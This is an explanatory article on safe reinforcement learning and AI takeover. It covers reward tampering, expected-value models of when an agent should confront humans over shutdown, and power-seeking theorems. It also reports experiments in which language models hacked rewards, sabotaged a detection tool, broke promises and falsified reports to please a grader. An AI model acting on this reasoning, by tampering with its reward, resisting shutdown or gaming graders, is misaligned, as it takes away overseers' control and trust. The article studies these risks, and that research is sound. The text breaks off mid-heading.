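# Safe reinforcement learning: can an agent learn from rewards without seeking to take over?

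## How reinforcement learning works, and what "safe" means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. Engineers have used it to fly helicopters and to beat one of the world's best Go players, and AI developers now use it to train language models. The designers supply the reward but don't have to show the agent how to do the task, which suits problems like chess, where it is easy to define winning but hard to explain how to win.

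In reinforcement learning, the reward reaches the agent through some channel, such as a sensor, a piece of software, or a person pressing a button. A known danger is that a capable enough agent might collect more reward by seizing this channel than by doing its task. Reward tampering means interfering with how the reward is computed or delivered instead of doing the task the designers meant to reward. Takeover means the agent gains control that humans cannot reverse, including control over its own reward. Safe reinforcement learning here means the search for agents that learn from rewards and have no motive to take over.

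### The loop, and what the agent maximises

The agent interacts with its environment, meaning everything outside the agent, in steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on the history, possibly with some randomness.

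The value of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect to collect by following it from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, commonly through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends.

Suppose an agent has three steps left and can choose between two policies. One earns a small reward at every step, and the other earns a reward only at the last step.

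| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 = 0.542 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

In the same world, an agent with γ = 0.9 picks the patient policy and an agent with γ = 0.5 picks the steady one. A policy's value is also an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the final reward of 1 arrives only six times in ten, the patient policy is worth 0.486 at γ = 0.9, and the agent picks the steady one instead.

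The discount factor therefore fixes a horizon, the distance into the future that matters to the choice. Leike measures it by the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction of the total weight. At γ = 0.9 the first 44 steps hold 99 percent of the weight; at γ = 0.99 it takes 459. (A step may last a millisecond or a day, so a discount factor means little until someone says how long a step is.)

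Designers can also put a hard limit on the agent's horizon by dividing the interaction into episodes, such as single games or tasks. The agent then counts only the reward within the current episode.

### Why theorists use whole histories

Most textbook theory treats the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation, called the state, contains everything from the history that the agent needs to know. Learning algorithms for this setting typically rely on visiting every state many times, so that the agent can average over its visits.

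This is a decent model of many video games but a poor one of an agent acting in the real world, for several reasons Leike gives. A shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing at home, because they can't see it from the store. Other people in the environment also learn and remember, so what they do next depends on more than the present scene. Some mistakes are also permanent. Unlike an agent that loses an Atari game and starts over, a robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again.

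The last reason is the one that matters for takeover. Humans cannot, by definition, reverse a takeover, so neither the agent nor its designers can learn about it from repeated visits. Theorists of advanced agents therefore let both the policy and the environment depend on the entire history. No entire history occurs twice, so the agent needs some other way to apply its experience to new situations.

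### An agent that weighs many world-models

The usual answer is Bayesian. A world-model is a hypothesis that predicts the next observation and reward from the history and the chosen action. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of world-models, often an infinite one, and gives each a weight, its prior. After every step it multiplies each weight by the probability which that model had assigned to what then happened, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It scores a policy by the weighted average of the policy's value under each model:

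V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π in ν)

Here π is the policy, ν runs over the world-models, and w(ν) is the current weight of ν.

Everything now depends on the prior. Most of this theory uses a prior that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work and favours short programs. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a short description, since a program only has to print "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no short description, because fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. Under the short-program prior, a world-model whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight.

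Suppose an agent is considering two world-models of a lever. In the first, which is ten bits long, every press gives a reward of 1. In the second, which is fifteen bits long, the first ten presses give 1 and all later presses give 0. The first model is five bits shorter, so the prior odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, in its favour. Ten presses that each give 1 leave those odds unchanged, because both models predicted them. Before the eleventh press, the agent therefore expects a reward of 32/33, or about 0.97. If that press gives 0, the first model's weight drops to zero.

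It matters for safety that past data cannot rule out a model that fits it but predicts something different tomorrow. Only the prior can keep such a model's weight low. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth if the true environment is among those the agent considers. He regards this as a weak assumption when the agent considers every computable environment. But the result covers only the policy the agent follows, so the agent may stay wrong forever about courses of action it never takes.

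### AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, joins the short-program prior over all computable environments to perfect planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line. At step k of a lifetime of m steps, the agent takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

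The last sum runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations o and rewards r in a branch, including those from past steps. The agent considers each possible action, each observation and reward that might follow, and its own best next action in each case, and so on until the end of its lifetime. It adds up the reward along every branch and weights the branch by the programs that would produce it. Then it takes the first action of the best plan.

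No computer can run AIXI. Hutter had described it as limit-computable, which means that some program could give provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI as first defined is not limit-computable. Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to establish when two actions have exactly equal value, although choosing between tied actions is easy. An agent that accepts any action within some small margin of the best is limit-computable under their revised definition, but nobody can tell when its provisional answer has become a good one.

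Researchers have built rough approximations of AIXI that learn Pac-Man and a small form of poker from scratch, but Leike notes that neural networks easily outperform them. He calls AIXI "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes what a strong reward maximiser does but leaves out the learning algorithm and its approximations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares it to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern combustion engine. The abstraction is useful for safety work. If a design stays safe only because its agent is too weak to find the dangerous plan, analysing an agent that overlooks no plan will expose this.

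Researchers dispute how far such results carry over to trained networks. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, treat AIXI as an idealisation of the simplicity bias that large neural networks show. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly presents the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small as a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is sceptical of the ideal itself. No computable method can predict well on every computable pattern, and he thinks the ideal predictor is reliable because it gives every hypothesis some weight, with no clear contribution from its preference for simplicity. Description lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most a constant, but for a given string that constant can be arbitrarily large.

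The choice of language can keep an agent from learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent is convinced that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent may therefore never depart from that policy, and so never find out whether the belief is true. Any theorem about "the" Bayesian agent is therefore about an agent with a particular prior.

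AIXI is also separate from its environment. It affects the environment only through its actions, and because it is not computable, it cannot appear in any of its own world-models. Real agents run on hardware that is part of the environment, and their actions can affect that hardware.

### Mentors, trusted policies and the distance between policies

Many safe designs add a mentor, which is a human or a known-safe policy that can choose actions in the agent's place while the agent is running. Ebtekar and Cohen have in mind human operators who can "take the wheel as needed", or AI policies that people already trust. Their mentor only has to know one safe action in each situation, which is much easier than recognising every catastrophe.

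A trusted policy is behaviour the designers would be content to see, usually that of human demonstrators, and it serves as a standard of comparison. Often the designers have only recordings of this behaviour, so they train a network to imitate it. This network can serve as a base policy, which further training improves on while keeping the agent close to it.

Closeness needs a measure, and the standard one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two policies P and Q facing the same choice it is

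KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

with the sum over the possible actions a. It gives the average evidence, in bits, that one of P's actions provides against its having come from Q. Say a trusted policy asks for permission half the time and goes ahead the other half, while the agent goes ahead nine times in ten. The divergence of the agent from the trusted policy is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, about 0.53 bits. After ten such choices an observer typically has 5.3 bits of evidence, odds of roughly 40 to 1 that the agent made them.

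The measure is asymmetric. In the same example, the divergence of the trusted policy from the agent is 0.74 bits. The agent's divergence from the trusted policy grows large when the agent favors actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. If the agent is certain to take an action that the trusted policy takes once in 1,024 times, the divergence is ten bits, and if the trusted policy never takes it, the divergence is infinite. A small divergence also limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the square root of half the divergence, measured in natural-log units. For the permission example, this limit is 0.43, and the true change is 0.4.

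### How developers train language-model agents with rewards

The same vocabulary fits current practice. Developers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Then they used verifiable rewards, where a checker decides whether, say, a mathematical answer is right. By late 2026, *SuffiCE* (2026) was calling agentic reinforcement learning, which draws rewards from interaction with an environment, a new mainstream paradigm. An action is now a piece of text or a call to a software tool, an observation is what the tool returns, and an episode is typically one task.

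The reward usually arrives once, at the end, for a correct final answer or a finished task. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out that every step then gets the same credit, whether or not it was useful. Some developers therefore reward individual tool calls, or have a second language model grade the steps.

Outsiders also have trouble judging such an agent because they usually cannot inspect the reward it learned to maximise. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that released research agents typically come with their policy and training data, but without a reward specification that anyone could rerun.

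### The older meaning of "safe"

Most papers with "safe reinforcement learning" in the title are about something other than whether an agent would seek to take over. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, find four uses of the term: steady performance under varying conditions, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for humans to intervene. The constraint version is the most common in recent work. It adds a cost to the Markov decision process, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the cost under a limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) and *SGPC* (2026) both build on this definition.

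A related line of research is about accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They deliberately leave superintelligent agents aside because they think such scenarios invite speculation and aren't needed to discuss accidents productively.

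A robot that puts a mop in an electrical outlet does not know enough, and better data or a better world model would help it. Takeover is a worry about agents that know a great deal. Amodei and colleagues made part of this distinction when they wrote that a badly chosen objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A cost limit protects only against harms that someone has specified as costs, and only while people still control how those costs are measured. An agent could satisfy every constraint in its specification for years and still prefer to take control if it got the chance. Whether it would prefer this depends on what it maximises and how far ahead it looks.

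## Why a capable reward maximiser would have a motive to take over

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably try to control its own reward, and that keeping this control would bring it into conflict with the people who built it. A badly chosen reward could make this worse, but the argument applies even when the reward is well chosen.

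### The box and the camera

The main example is a magic box whose screen displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. Nobody knows how to build such a box, but supposing it exists rules out the usual explanation for bad behaviour, that the designers measured the wrong thing. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward.

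Two world-models fit everything the agent then sees. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number that reaches the camera. The two numbers are always the same while nothing is between the box and the camera, so the agent's observations don't change the relative odds that its prior gave the two models. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent" by watching.

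However, the agent can run a test by writing a 1 on a sheet of paper and holding it in front of the camera. The proximal model predicts a reward of 1, and the distal model predicts whatever the box displays. The reward comes through the camera, so it is 1, and the distal model loses its weight. Any test of this kind favours the proximal model, since the agent learns the result through the same camera. If a supervisor notices the paper and gives a reward of 0 the next day as a punishment, the agent learns that getting caught leads to low numbers at the camera. That gives it a reason to hide the paper better, and the distal model doesn't regain its weight.

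The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the proximal model is unlikely. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step and γ is 0.99, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. If the distal model is right, a one-step test loses the agent 0.8. If the proximal model is right, the agent gains an extra 0.2 at this step and every later one, worth 20 in total. The test is therefore worth running unless the agent's odds against the proximal model are longer than 25 to 1. Under the short-program prior, a difference of just under five bits in description length gives those odds. At γ = 0.999, the break-even odds are 250 to 1, or about eight bits. A designer who relies on the prior to prevent the test therefore needs a stronger bias for an agent that looks further ahead. It isn't obvious where that bias would come from, because "the number on the screen" and "the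 number in the image" are about equally simple ideas.

### From tampering to control

People can take down a sheet of paper in front of the camera, repair the camera, retrain the agent or switch it off. An agent that has learned to care about the number the camera reads wants that number to stay at 1 throughout its planning horizon, and the people in charge are the most likely to change it. To secure the reward permanently, the agent has to remove their ability to interfere.

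A modest amount of security would not satisfy the agent either. If the chance of losing control is one in a thousand, lowering it to one in ten thousand still raises the expected reward, and the agent has no other use for the energy and materials this takes. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as the agent outcompeting people for resources such as energy and leaving none for growing food. The agent would not need to be hostile towards people to do this.

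### The assumptions, and the designs that deny them

The argument applies to an agent that plans toward a learned goal in an environment it doesn't fully know. It also rests on six explicit assumptions, most of which Cohen and colleagues state as claims about what is likely, so it is an informal argument and not a theorem. Anyone who wants to build a safe agent can look for a design that makes one of the assumptions false.

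| Premise | Designs that deny it |
|---|---|
| Setting: the agent plans over a long time toward a goal it learns from data | Myopic agents don't plan over a long time. Systems that only imitate people have no reward to pursue. |
| It can think up explanations of its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | Only weak or narrow agents |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it could gain by learning more | Agents held close to a trusted policy, which don't simply take the plan with the highest expected reward; pessimistic agents, which judge plans by bad outcomes |
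| It has no strong built-in bias toward the distal model | Designs that change what the agent evaluates, so that tampering gains it nothing |
| Testing the two models against each other costs little under either | Agents that leave unfamiliar situations to a mentor; agents that expect to lose a good position if they gamble |
| With a wide enough choice of actions, taking control is probably possible unless some theoretical argument rules it out | Agents in physical isolation, usually with a short horizon as well |
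| An advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | No design of the agent itself; only defences around it |

The designs match the premises only loosely, and some violate more than one. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all five approaches they discuss: myopia, imitation, risk aversion, quantilization (choosing at random among the better actions that a trusted policy might take) and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring the goal from human behaviour).

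The argument needs the premises about possibility and winning to get from tampering to catastrophe. It is about agents capable enough to make these premises true, though the premises can seem far-fetched when applied to present systems. An agent that satisfies the earlier premises could still stay harmless for years because it expects to lose.

### When an attempt pays

An agent with a motive to take over still has to decide whether to try. Suppose again that honest work earns 0.8 per step. A successful takeover earns 1 per step for ever, a failed one earns 0 for ever, and the result comes at once. If q is the probability of success, then

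value of honest work = 0.8 / (1 − γ)

value of an attempt = q / (1 − γ)

The discount factor cancels, and attempting a takeover has the higher expected return only if the probability of success, q, is above 0.8. If the takeover takes time and the agent gets no reward in the meantime, q has to be higher, especially for an agent with a short horizon. A higher reward for honest work therefore weakens the motive to take over. For example, if honest work earned a reward of 0.99 per step, the agent would need to be more than 99 percent sure of success.

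This assumes that the honest agent keeps its job for ever. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, adds the risk that people will switch it off. A cooperative agent earns r per step, and at each step there is a probability p that humans shut it down permanently. An agent that confronts them pays a cost C once, earns nothing else on that step, and then earns r per step with no further risk:

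value of cooperating = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of confronting = −C + γr / (1 − γ)

The reward per step is the same whether the agent cooperates or confronts, so the whole gain from confrontation comes from ending the threat of shutdown. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth 50.25r and confrontation is worth 99r minus its cost, C. The agent should confront unless C exceeds 48.75r, the reward from almost 49 steps. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 9.17r and confrontation at most 9r, so the agent should cooperate even if C is zero, because confrontation still uses up a step that would have earned reward. When C is zero, the two options are equally good at γ = 1/(1 + √p), which is 0.909 for p = 0.01.

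Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. With the numbers above, honest work at 0.8 per step with a one percent shutdown risk is worth 40.2 at γ = 0.99, and a successful takeover is worth about 100. If a takeover can fail, attempting one has a higher expected value than honest work when the probability of success is above about 0.4, half the earlier threshold. If the attempt reduced the agent's total reward by 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.5.

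The off-switch is people's main protection, but in this model it also gives the agent a reason to act against them. Saklakov proves that no stable peace is possible if the agent loses nothing by confronting humans and both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. Either the agent moves first or people shut it down to prevent this. But the model treats p as fixed, whatever the agent does. If people reliably shut down only the agents that misbehave, a cooperative agent faces a small p and has much less to gain. Saklakov's safe case is also of limited use. It defines an aligned agent as one for which C is practically infinite, which restates what a designer wants without helping to produce it.

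### Why other goals can lead to the same place

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that does not depend on an agent having any special interest in reward signals. It applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where the agent knows the environment perfectly and acts optimally, and the reward depends only on the state.

Suppose the agent can either shut down, which is a state it can never leave, or move to an intermediate state from which it can choose any of three other permanent states. The four permanent states have different rewards, and γ is close enough to 1 that only the final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18.

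The theorem generalises this count. Suppose the outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of all those available after a second. Then for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. For permanent outcomes such as shutdown, the result applies to agents that care almost entirely about the long run.

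Saklakov writes that a misaligned agent will avoid shutdown for "almost any reward function", a stronger claim than the theorem supports. In the fork, three quarters of the reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown, and that share approaches one only as the number of alternatives to shutdown grows. Designers also don't pick rewards at random. They could deliberately choose one of the six assignments that favour shutdown, but the agent would then have no reason to stay on and work. The theorem leaves out learning, and avoiding shutdown in a small diagram is very different from defeating human opponents. The theorem still gives a reason to expect that many kinds of long-term goals favour keeping options open.

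### Does a trained network pursue its reward?

Turner himself made the best-known objection to the idea that reinforcement learners seek reward. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward is a tool for changing a network, and that the network need not end up pursuing reward.

The simplest training rule makes his point clear. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights θ by

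θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | history)

Here π is the policy and α sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient term ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action taken more likely. The reward only scales the adjustment. It may never appear among the network's inputs, and the rule doesn't require the network to have a concept of reward, let alone a plan to get more of it. The rule strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. AIXI is very different, because its definition includes a search for the plan with the most reward.

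*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and the agent learned to run to the right, where the coin had been. It didn't learn to pursue the coin, let alone the number in the computer's memory that recorded the reward. Exploration also matters, because training can't reinforce tampering with the reward if the agent never tries it. The agent might later be clever enough to see that tampering would bring a huge reward and still decline, much as a person can know that heroin feels good and not want to try it.

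The objection shows that a learner that receives reward need not become an agent that wants it, but it does less to weaken the conclusion about takeover. A network that ends up with some other long-term goal still has reason to avoid shutdown and to control its training, because more training might change that goal. The 2022 argument also doesn't require the agent to value reward for its own sake. An agent that treats reward as evidence of what success is, and deliberately pursues success, faces the same ambiguity about the box and the camera.

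Another reply is that sceptics are making a strong prediction of their own. The blog Cold Takes, in its appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, proposes that sceptics test it by finding a capability that a model has, designing rewards that favour using it, and correctly predicting that the model will do some other particular thing. In an imaginary example, a model rewarded for approaching red objects goes to purple ones. The coin agent is a partial success for the sceptics, but running right and collecting the coin were the same behaviour throughout its training. The training rule pushes an agent toward seeking reward when doing so would have earned more than the alternative.

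*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a pattern of thought spreads during training if it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, and that it also benefits if the network's implicit prior favours it. If two motives produce identical behaviour in training, the rewards cannot favour one over the other, so only the prior matters. For example, an honest worker and a reward seeker might behave identically under good supervision.

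Varied training may favour reward seeking. Suppose the training covers a thousand kinds of task. A habit that suits one kind gets reinforcement in one episode out of a thousand, while the thought "work out what the grader checks, and do that" can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy mathematical model. With enough variety, the reward-seeking thought becomes dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. The boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a general quantitative framework for such selection pressures, tested in several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied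 training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking. The theory covers which traits spread and why, but it doesn't show whether a particular model already had the trait, or what the model would do with an opportunity to seize control.

A network could also do well in training by pursuing something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible, and that they carry different risks. The classic reward seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, while an agent that wants training to preserve it has a reason to plan much further ahead.

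### Experiments on language models

There is now little doubt that models learn to exploit a faulty reward when they can easily find a way to do so. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games that each had a loophole, including one that allowed reward tampering. Training often taught models to use the loopholes without anyone telling them to. This answers the point about exploration for tampering that an agent can stumble upon. A takeover is harder to stumble upon because it takes many steps and earns no reward until the end.

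In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the program with a signal that made failed tests look like passes. As it did so, it also behaved worse on other tests, in ways that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

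One of their remedies bears directly on Turner's objection. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost constantly, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Since the rewards and the cheating were much the same with or without that instruction, reward alone evidently didn't determine the model's dispositions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists this remedy with two others that worked, which were preventing the cheating and using more diverse safety training.

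The wider misalignment is hard to reproduce reliably. According to the same article, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, on competitive programming problems. The models consistently learned to cheat. Some also became misaligned in other ways, particularly in tests about disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague, but this varied between models and runs. Anthropic's result also depended on telling the model about the cheats and choosing environments where they worked. Sabotaging a detection tool resembles protecting a source of reward, but the study doesn't show that the model sabotaged the tool for that reason.

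Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether models act on what they think gets rewarded. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about the grader, the process that scores its outputs. To measure this, they fine-tune the model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which the grader has a particular preference, then observe how the model's behaviour changes. Stating the preference in the prompt works badly, because models may disbelieve it or recognise a test.

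They first tried this with one authority at a time, and it failed. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must approve of EU law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style and users who prefer the opposite. In a second copy the preferences are reversed. The measure is

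grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each model favoured.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, which it then found it needed to finish its task.

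| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 percent of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary of the work, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

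Models with a record of cheating also scored higher. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 differed much less from the original, but Redwood had already judged that it had adopted cheating less thoroughly.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of Turner's objection, which holds that reward is no part of what a network pursues. Work at Anthropic, cited by Højmark and colleagues, also counts against it. Researchers found a representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, and when they suppressed the representation's influence, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

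A model may do what it thinks the grader likes without being willing to seize control of the grader. The o3 experiments covered a narrow range of tasks and gave the model no opportunity to take over. They also don't show whether o3 values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a common reaction to o3's reasoning was that the model only wanted reward within the current episode and was therefore less worrying. Its own interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

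The trend may not hold for other training runs either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the comparison on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. If variety in training favours reward-seeking, only some runs should produce it, but this doesn't show that variety explains the difference between Olmo and o3.

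## Choosing the proposition to prove

Experiments on current models cannot settle what a far more capable agent would do with a real chance to seize control. A proof could, at least for an idealised agent, but "the agent will not take over" is not yet a mathematical statement. The theory describes only histories, policies and rewards, and has no terms for "humans" or "control". Designers therefore prove a different statement, and how much their proof guarantees about takeover depends on how closely that statement is connected to it.

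### Six statements that designers prove

Here hₜ is the history before step t, aₜ is the action at step t, and V(π) is the agent's own estimate of the value of a policy π.

- Nothing outside the episode is useful to the agent.
  V(π | s) = V(π | s′), for every policy π and any two states s and s′ in which the agent could leave the outside world
- The agent never causes an unprecedented event before its mentor does.
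  (hₜ, aₜ) ∉ E or the mentor chose aₜ, at every step t before which the event E has not happened
- The agent never takes an action the mentor would never take.
  m(aₜ | hₜ) > 0 at every step t, where m is the mentor's policy
- A bad outcome is at most a fixed factor likelier than under a trusted policy.
  P(B under π) ≤ k · P(B under τ), for every outcome B, where π is the agent's policy and τ the trusted one
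- The agent gains nothing by tampering or by avoiding shutdown.
  V(π) ≤ V(π′), where π is any policy that does either and π′ is the best policy that does neither
- Expected cost stays under a limit.
  Expected value of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d, where cₜ is the cost at step t

The statement about episodes comes from *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). The paper's agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and counts only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent has received every reward it counts before it can affect anything outside. This is true of the actual room, but the agent acts on its own world-model, which may be wrong. As with the box and the camera, its experience can also fit a second model, in which the real reward is a number in the computer's memory. A deceived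 operator might start a process that later alters that number.

The fixed factor is the idea behind quantilization. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might select the rotten one. An agent that picks at random from the best one percent of a trusted policy's options has a factor of 100. The factor has to cover the whole history because factors at separate steps multiply. A factor of 2 at each of 20 steps allows a factor of about a million overall.

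The statement about tampering and shutdown removes two motives but not others. Ebtekar and Cohen describe an agent that plans as though nobody will ever press its shutdown button, so it doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it. If the agent learns that its operators would scrap an agent that ignored the button, it may "play dead" when they press it. Playing dead could reduce its reward, so it may also seek power over the operators.

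Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish cost limits of different strengths, which can apply to the expected total, to the probability that the total exceeds some threshold, or to every step. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) rejects limits on the expected total because low costs at some steps can make up for high costs at others, so such a limit doesn't guarantee that every state is safe. Discounting weakens this limit further. Suppose a takeover has a cost of 1,000, the limit is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A takeover certain to happen at step 1,000 then adds only 0.04 to the expected total. An immediate takeover with a probability of one in a thousand also stays within the limit.

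### Writing a takeover as an event

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an event as a set E of histories that each end in an action. The event happens at step t if the pair (hₜ, aₜ) is in E, and it is unprecedented until the first time it happens. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of all histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

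Putting "humans can no longer change the agent's reward" into this form takes some work. "Can" refers to an attempt that people may never make, so the definition must specify one, such as the operators trying to set the reward to zero. "No longer" refers to the whole future, which no finite history contains, so it has to become a prediction with a time limit. The prediction should also be tied to the action that causes the loss of control. Otherwise the event might happen at an irrelevant step months after the decisive email.

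That gives a question: "After this action, would any attempt by the operators to set the agent's reward to zero probably fail for the next year?" Someone has to answer it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, suggest how, for the event that an agent gets destroyed. A particular person at a computer terminal is in principle a probability distribution over answers, given what is on the screen. If J is that distribution, the event is

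E = {(h, a) : J("yes" | the question, h, a) > 0.9}

This is a complete definition, although nobody could write J out. Writing it out is unnecessary because the theorems about unprecedented events cover every event in a large class, including ones the designers never thought of.

The definition still has weaknesses. The judge sees only the agent's actions, observations and rewards, and may not understand what a long piece of code will do once it leaves the agent's computer. The strength of the guarantee also depends on how complex the event is. Cohen and Hutter require that a program be able to decide quickly enough whether the event has happened. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the loss the agent fears has to double with every extra bit in the event's description, and a description of a human judge would be enormously long.

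It may be more useful to choose a simpler event that would precede takeover. For example, a short program can check whether the agent has sent a message to an address not on an approved list. If every route to takeover begins with such a message, and the mentor never sends one, then a guarantee that the agent won't send one also prevents takeover. But if the mentor ever sends one, that sets a precedent, and the guarantee no longer provides this protection.

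### Which statements imply which

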